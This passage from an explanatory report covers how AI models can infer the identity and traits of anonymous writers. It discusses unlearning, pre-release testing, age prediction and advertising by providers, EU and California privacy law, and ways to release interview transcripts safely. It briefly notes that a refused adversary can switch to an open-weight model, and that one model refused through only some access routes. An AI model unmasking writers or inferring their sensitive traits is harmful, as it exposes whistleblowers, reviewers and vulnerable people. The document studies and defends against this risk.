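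The gap between closed and open-weight models is much smaller for other tasks. Llama models inferred gender well from blogs and private chats, and two of the five best set-ups for tracing Wen and Li's simulated professionals used open-weight models. Providers of closed models can do far less to prevent these inferences, because an adversary who is refused can switch to an open model and lose little accuracy.

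### Removing a person from a model

If a model can name writers because of what it learned about them in training, its developer might try to remove that information from the model. Authors can't do this themselves. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts from the web doesn't remove what models have already learned from them.

The simplest approach is to leave a person's writing out of the training data for the next model. But somebody first has to find all of it, including copies and quotations on other sites. An author with a secret account would have to tell the developer which account it is, revealing the link the author wants to hide.

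Providers can alter a trained model to remove information about a writer without waiting for a new model, but it is difficult to verify that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers, for example, kept much of the demographic information they had been trained to discard. Similarly, an altered model might fail to name the writer in a quick test but succeed after longer reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 identify people about whom it had learned only a little.

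Successful removal would also disadvantage writers who publish under their own names, because the model could no longer recommend or credit their work. It would prevent the model from recognizing an author, but the model could still infer who wrote a text from clues or a web search.

### Tests before release

Before applying any of these controls, a provider needs to know how well its model can infer who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues published their results for Fable 5.2 on 24 November, 15 days after the model's release. If outsiders could measure this ability that quickly, the developer could have measured it before release, when it could still change or delay the model.

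The test texts have to be private or newly written, because a model may have memorized older public ones. They should also come from people with very different amounts of public writing, since testing only famous novelists would exaggerate the risk to most people, and testing only people who rarely post would hide the risk to those who publish more. The ICML reviews suit this purpose unusually well, but only one researcher has access to them. A developer could instead pay consenting volunteers for unpublished writing.

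Testing with only plain prompts would miss part of the risk. Testers should also use maximum reasoning effort and web search, and they should add few-shot prompting and bootstrapping to test how well a model infers an author's traits. They also need to test every way of reaching the model, since someone who tried Fable 5.2 only through Claude Code would have concluded that it usually refuses. Developers should report wrong names and groundless guesses along with accuracy. The system card, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, is the natural place for these figures.

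A developer that releases weights has the strongest reason to run such tests, because it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### When the provider makes the inference

Usage policies restrict the people who use a model. They don't cover what the provider may infer about those users, although it is better placed to make such inferences than almost anyone. The provider has the whole conversation history, often has a name and payment details, and can read the model's activations.

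Age prediction is the hardest case because it protects people by inferring a trait they may not have stated. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate whether ChatGPT users were under 18, so it could apply stricter settings to teenagers. If the estimate was uncertain, OpenAI would treat the user as a minor unless they proved they were an adult.

Errors in classifying users by age are unavoidable, but the provider can choose whether they fall more on minors or adults. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and a system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 90,000 adults. A more cautious setting might miss only 2,000 minors but wrongly flag 225,000 adults. That may be reasonable if a wrongly flagged adult only gets a more restricted chatbot, but it is harder to defend if the adult must submit a passport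 to correct the mistake.

The evidence gives little reason to expect very low error rates when models infer age from text. Llama 3.3 was barely better than a conventional classifier at inferring the ages of real ChatGPT users, and several models mistook a 17-year-old's formal exam answer for an adult's. A provider's system can do better by using other signals, such as when someone is active, but teenagers who write like adults are still among the most likely to be mistaken for adults.

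An appeal can require more personal information than the original guess. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask the holders of some flagged accounts for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic described this as a way for a small group of users to appeal instead of losing their accounts. Critics object to the data retention policies of Persona, which carries out the checks, and to its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. A pseudonymous user who appeals successfully also gives the provider or its contractor their legal name.

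Personalization is a weaker reason to guess users' traits than protecting children, but users may welcome it. Someone who writes like a beginner probably wants a simpler explanation. Personalization becomes a problem when the guess is wrong or the user can't see it. In the dashboard study, for example, a model kept suggesting dresses to a man. Letting users see and correct such guesses would take the provider little effort and wouldn't require users to show identity documents.

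Advertising gives the provider a reason to infer traits mainly for somebody else's benefit. An advertiser can profit from guesses that are often wrong, so poor accuracy wouldn't remove that incentive. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists an addendum on personal data processed through its advertising tools. This doesn't show that OpenAI infers sensitive traits for advertisers.

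The same estimate of a user's age could serve all three purposes. A provider that made the estimate only to protect minors could store just the resulting setting and keep it out of its advertising system. Users can't verify that it has done so, so they have to rely on the provider's word or on someone with the legal power to check.

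## Rules for those who publish text or hold inferences about its authors

In the European Union, data protection authorities have the legal power to check what companies infer about people. This power also covers companies that aren't bound by any provider's rules, such as one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Whoever holds a text can often prevent such inferences by not releasing it.

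### Is a guess personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Suppose a marketing company works out the night nurse's name from forum posts and adds "probably diabetic" to its database. The nurse never wrote this, and it may be false.

A model's guess about an author is personal data even if it is wrong. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his marked script. The Court of Justice of the EU held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person, so the examiner's comments counted as well as the answers. A model's guess is also an assessment. The definition of personal data doesn't require the information to be true, and the law obliges whoever holds inaccurate personal data to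 correct or erase it. The person described could demand a correction, but would first have to find out that the entry exists.

Under the GDPR, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their health, interests or location. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, but a company that profiles someone needs a lawful basis, such as consent, and must respect that person's rights to information and, in many cases, to object.

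The word "identifiable" is harder to apply. It covers anyone whom others could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use, so unchanged anonymous text can become personal data as deanonymization gets easier. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification.

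The draft has three tests, which the law firm Sidley describes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026): whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other information, or infer enough about the person to single them out. A link counts even if it is only probable. Data that fail a test need further analysis but aren't automatically personal. The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero, but *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that it must be insignificant.

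### Guesses about sensitive traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, or that concern their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody may process such data without a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

In case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that this covers facts a reader has to work out. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including details about the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but the court held that publishing it counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. A model that guesses a writer's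 religion from forum posts makes the same kind of deduction.

The ruling did not settle whether the ban covers incorrect deductions. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of data from other websites, the same court held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct.

Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any writing sensitive. A post that mentions "my husband" or a low-salt diet may reveal something protected, and a forum can't practically get explicit consent for every such remark. Later judgments may therefore narrow the rule. An exception is much harder to justify when someone sets out to infer a protected trait, as a company does when it runs a religion classifier over a million posts.

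California's privacy law avoids some of this argument because its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people can ask to see the inferences a business has generated about them, even those based on public information. But the law mainly covers for-profit businesses that have large revenues or trade in many people's data, so it doesn't cover a university or a stalker.

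### Proposals to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information shouldn't count as personal data for an organization that can't identify the person it's about. Under that proposal, a data broker could have inferred traits from millions of pseudonymous posts without being subject to the GDPR, as long as it had no realistic way to name the writers itself.

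The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states rejected it in their negotiating position of October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. One of the European Parliament's lead drafters also opposes it, Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The Parliament had not yet agreed its position in October, so the old definition of personal data still applies.

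Case law already includes a limited version of this idea. An EU agency had asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments, then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte without the writers' names. The Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who hold them, but that such comments aren't personal data for recipients who can't identify the writers. The agency still had to tell people in advance that it might share their comments. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* notes that the court interprets the two laws in the same way.

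A recipient's software now partly determines whether it can identify a writer. A consultancy with a web-searching agent may be able to name people it could not have traced in 2017.

### Is writing style biometric?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover age, gender or health. If writing style were biometric data, much of the inference that worries gay or religious writers would be illegal in Europe, regardless of purpose.

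The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic. Habits such as Hamilton's use of "upon" can identify a writer, and researchers who identify programmers from their code compare coding style with behavioural biometrics.

On the other hand, the Act's examples are facial images and fingerprints, and people can edit their writing in a way they can't edit their faces. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans also point against it. For systems that detect emotions, they treat the way someone types as biometric but not the content of their writing. But the guidelines aren't binding, and this passage concerns a different ban.

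The second view seems stronger, though no published ruling or fine appears to have tested it. Even if style did count, the ban would leave a large gap, because models rely heavily on what people write about. A system could infer that someone is Catholic from a remark about Sunday Mass without measuring style.

The answer would also affect the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include some biometric ones. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May to revise the timetable for these duties.

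### Whom the laws miss

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who profiles an ex-partner at home and tells nobody may therefore fall outside it, although stalking laws could still apply. Posting the profile on the open web ends the exemption, as the Court of Justice decided in 2003, but by then the profile is already public.

The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the EU, but a regulator in Dublin can do little about a company with no staff or assets in Europe. The GDPR does not cover national security, and separate rules apply to the police. A government outside the EU that hunts for gay men is unlikely to have a law that forbids it from doing so.

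These laws work best against companies that can be found and that penalties would hurt. They offer little protection from an unknown person using an open-weight model, so a group that publishes people's words can't rely on the law to prevent misuse.

### Releasing interview transcripts

Suppose a research group has interviewed 200 hospital workers about night shifts, including the nurse with the allotment. It wants other researchers to be able to use the transcripts, and it has these options:

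| Option | Remaining risk | Research value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with names removed | High, and likely to grow | Full |
| Publish after thorough redaction | Lower, but some clues remain | Loses details of careers and workplaces |
| Publish a rewritten version | Lower, but the main facts may survive | Keeps the themes, but not the participants' own words |
| Give approved researchers access | Depends on the readers and the security | Nearly full, for fewer people |
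| Publish summaries only | Lowest, if they avoid quotations and unusual cases | Nobody can check the analysis |

Removing names isn't enough. Wen and Li matched 3.4% of Anthropic's redacted interviews to a person. At that rate, about seven people in this study would be matched. Hospital workers may be harder to find online than scientists, but their managers know far more about them than a web search would reveal. If anything like this share of interviews can really be identified, the risk doesn't seem insignificant in the EDPB's sense.

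The risk will probably grow, because models are improving and a published transcript can't be withdrawn. Wen and Li tested models on 143 simulated interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The first is a small model, so the comparison overstates the progress between those dates, but the group still has to plan for readers with better models than it can test today.

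Redaction works better if the group knows where to look. In the same simulated interviews, the first of eight answers contained 48% of the identifying facts, because people began by introducing themselves. The group could withhold that answer and lose little information about night shifts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model identifies the interview's main topic, keeps the details that bear on it and generalizes the rest. Here it would keep the mention of bad sleep and drop the tram. But a later researcher studying how night workers get to hospital would then find nothing, and new uses like this are a major reason to share data.

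Another drawback of replacing true details with false ones is that other researchers might take the false details for findings. In Wen and Li's test, the replacements kept every model from identifying the interviewee in only 44 of the 143 interviews. False details may also point to the wrong person, who never took part in the study or consented to anything. Across Wen and Li's main tests, when the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

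With controlled access, approved researchers might read the transcripts on a secure server from which they can't copy them. They would normally sign a promise not to identify anyone, but under the EDPB's draft a contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one. Cutting the server off from the web would stop searches, but a language model could still identify people from memory. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the simulated interviewees without searching. Those people all had public web pages, so the figure for hospital workers should be much lower. The group should still decide which models users may run.

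The judgment in C-184/20 suggests that the group could ask whether publishing to fewer readers would serve the purpose equally well. The court noted that anyone in the world could read the Lithuanian declarations, and that lawmakers had not considered this question. It also rejected a shortage of staff to check declarations as a reason for putting them online.

### The case for openness

Open data let outsiders find mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues could show that much of the apparent elicitation gap for gender came from a weak plain prompt because the blog corpus and the original code were available. Li could demonstrate the risk in Anthropic's interviews only because Anthropic had published them. A committee that controls access may turn away critics, and it tends to favour researchers at well-known universities who have time for the paperwork. Some participants also want the public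 to read what they said, and a cautious research group can prevent that.

In C-184/20, the court accepted that the public might need to know about an official's business interests, or about gifts worth more than €150, since these could reveal corruption. The argument for publishing is strongest when the writers hold power over others or the text reveals little that is private.

The best choice for the hospital study is probably to publish its questions, method of analysis and careful summaries, and to give approved researchers access to the full transcripts. The group could also publish any transcript whose speakers have read the edited version and still agree to its release. Wen and Li were more cautious with their own data, although their interviews were invented. They withheld both the transcripts and the answers, and are designing a service that would let others run tests under controlled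 access.

### Peer reviews, forums and whistleblowers

Controlled access does little to protect peer reviewers, because the paper's authors have to read the review and are the people most likely to retaliate. The ICML reviews were never public, yet Claude Fable 5.2 could name more than half of their writers. An editor could cut unnecessary citations of the reviewer's own work or send a summary instead of the full review, but a summary may omit technical detail that would improve the paper.

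Publishing reviews gives them many more readers, but it also lets those readers judge whether the authors answered the criticism. *Nature* extended this practice to all newly submitted research papers in June 2025, and its reviewers stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. Letting each reviewer decide whether their review is published would be safer. Desai and colleagues published their results only on 24 November 2026, so journals and conferences have had less than two weeks to respond.

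Forums have to let people read their posts. Lermen and colleagues argue that platforms should reconsider their policies, but acknowledge that the text attackers use is also what makes these communities valuable. A platform could restrict bulk downloads, but this wouldn't stop someone from reading a single account's posts. It could also let members ask about an illness under a one-off name, so that clues from their different posts don't add up. The EDPB has adopted guidelines on how web scraping for generative AI fits with data protection law, as IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) reports.

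The argument against open release is clearest for whistleblowers' reports, because very few people need to read them. EU whistleblowing law already requires those who receive a report to protect the writer's name and any information from which someone could deduce the writer's identity. An investigator can reword the accusation and support it with documents that many employees could have seen, though this may weaken the case.

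### What deletion can and can't do

Deleting old posts before a developer collects its training data may keep them out of future models, but it doesn't change existing models or remove other people's copies. Researchers still test models on the blog posts collected in 2004 for *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, whether or not the bloggers have since deleted them.

Deletion helps against web search, since an agent can't find a page that no longer exists. It helps less against a model like Kimi K3, which in Wen and Li's tests often produced the right name before it searched. Authors therefore gain most by deleting early, and a group that is unsure about a release should wait, because it can always publish later.

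### What to promise participants

Many consent forms promise that answers will be anonymous. A group that plans to share transcripts often can't guarantee this, even if it removes every name. In Li's view, the text that accompanied Anthropic's interviews emphasized the benefits of the research and downplayed the risk that readers would identify participants. Consent to publication means less if participants think removing their names will hide their identity.

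An honest form for the hospital study might read:

> We will remove your name and workplace. A reader may still be able to work out who you are, perhaps with the help of AI, and this may become easier in future. You can let us publish the edited interview, share it only with approved researchers, or keep it within our team. You can read it before you decide. Once we publish it, we cannot take back copies.

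This wording will probably lead some people to refuse or say less, and those with the most to lose may drop out first. The study would then miss some of the experiences that are most important to record. Participants should have a real option to keep the interview within the team, even if that leaves the shared data incomplete. A participant also can't consent for a colleague who appears in the story, so the group has to protect the colleague whatever the participant chooses.
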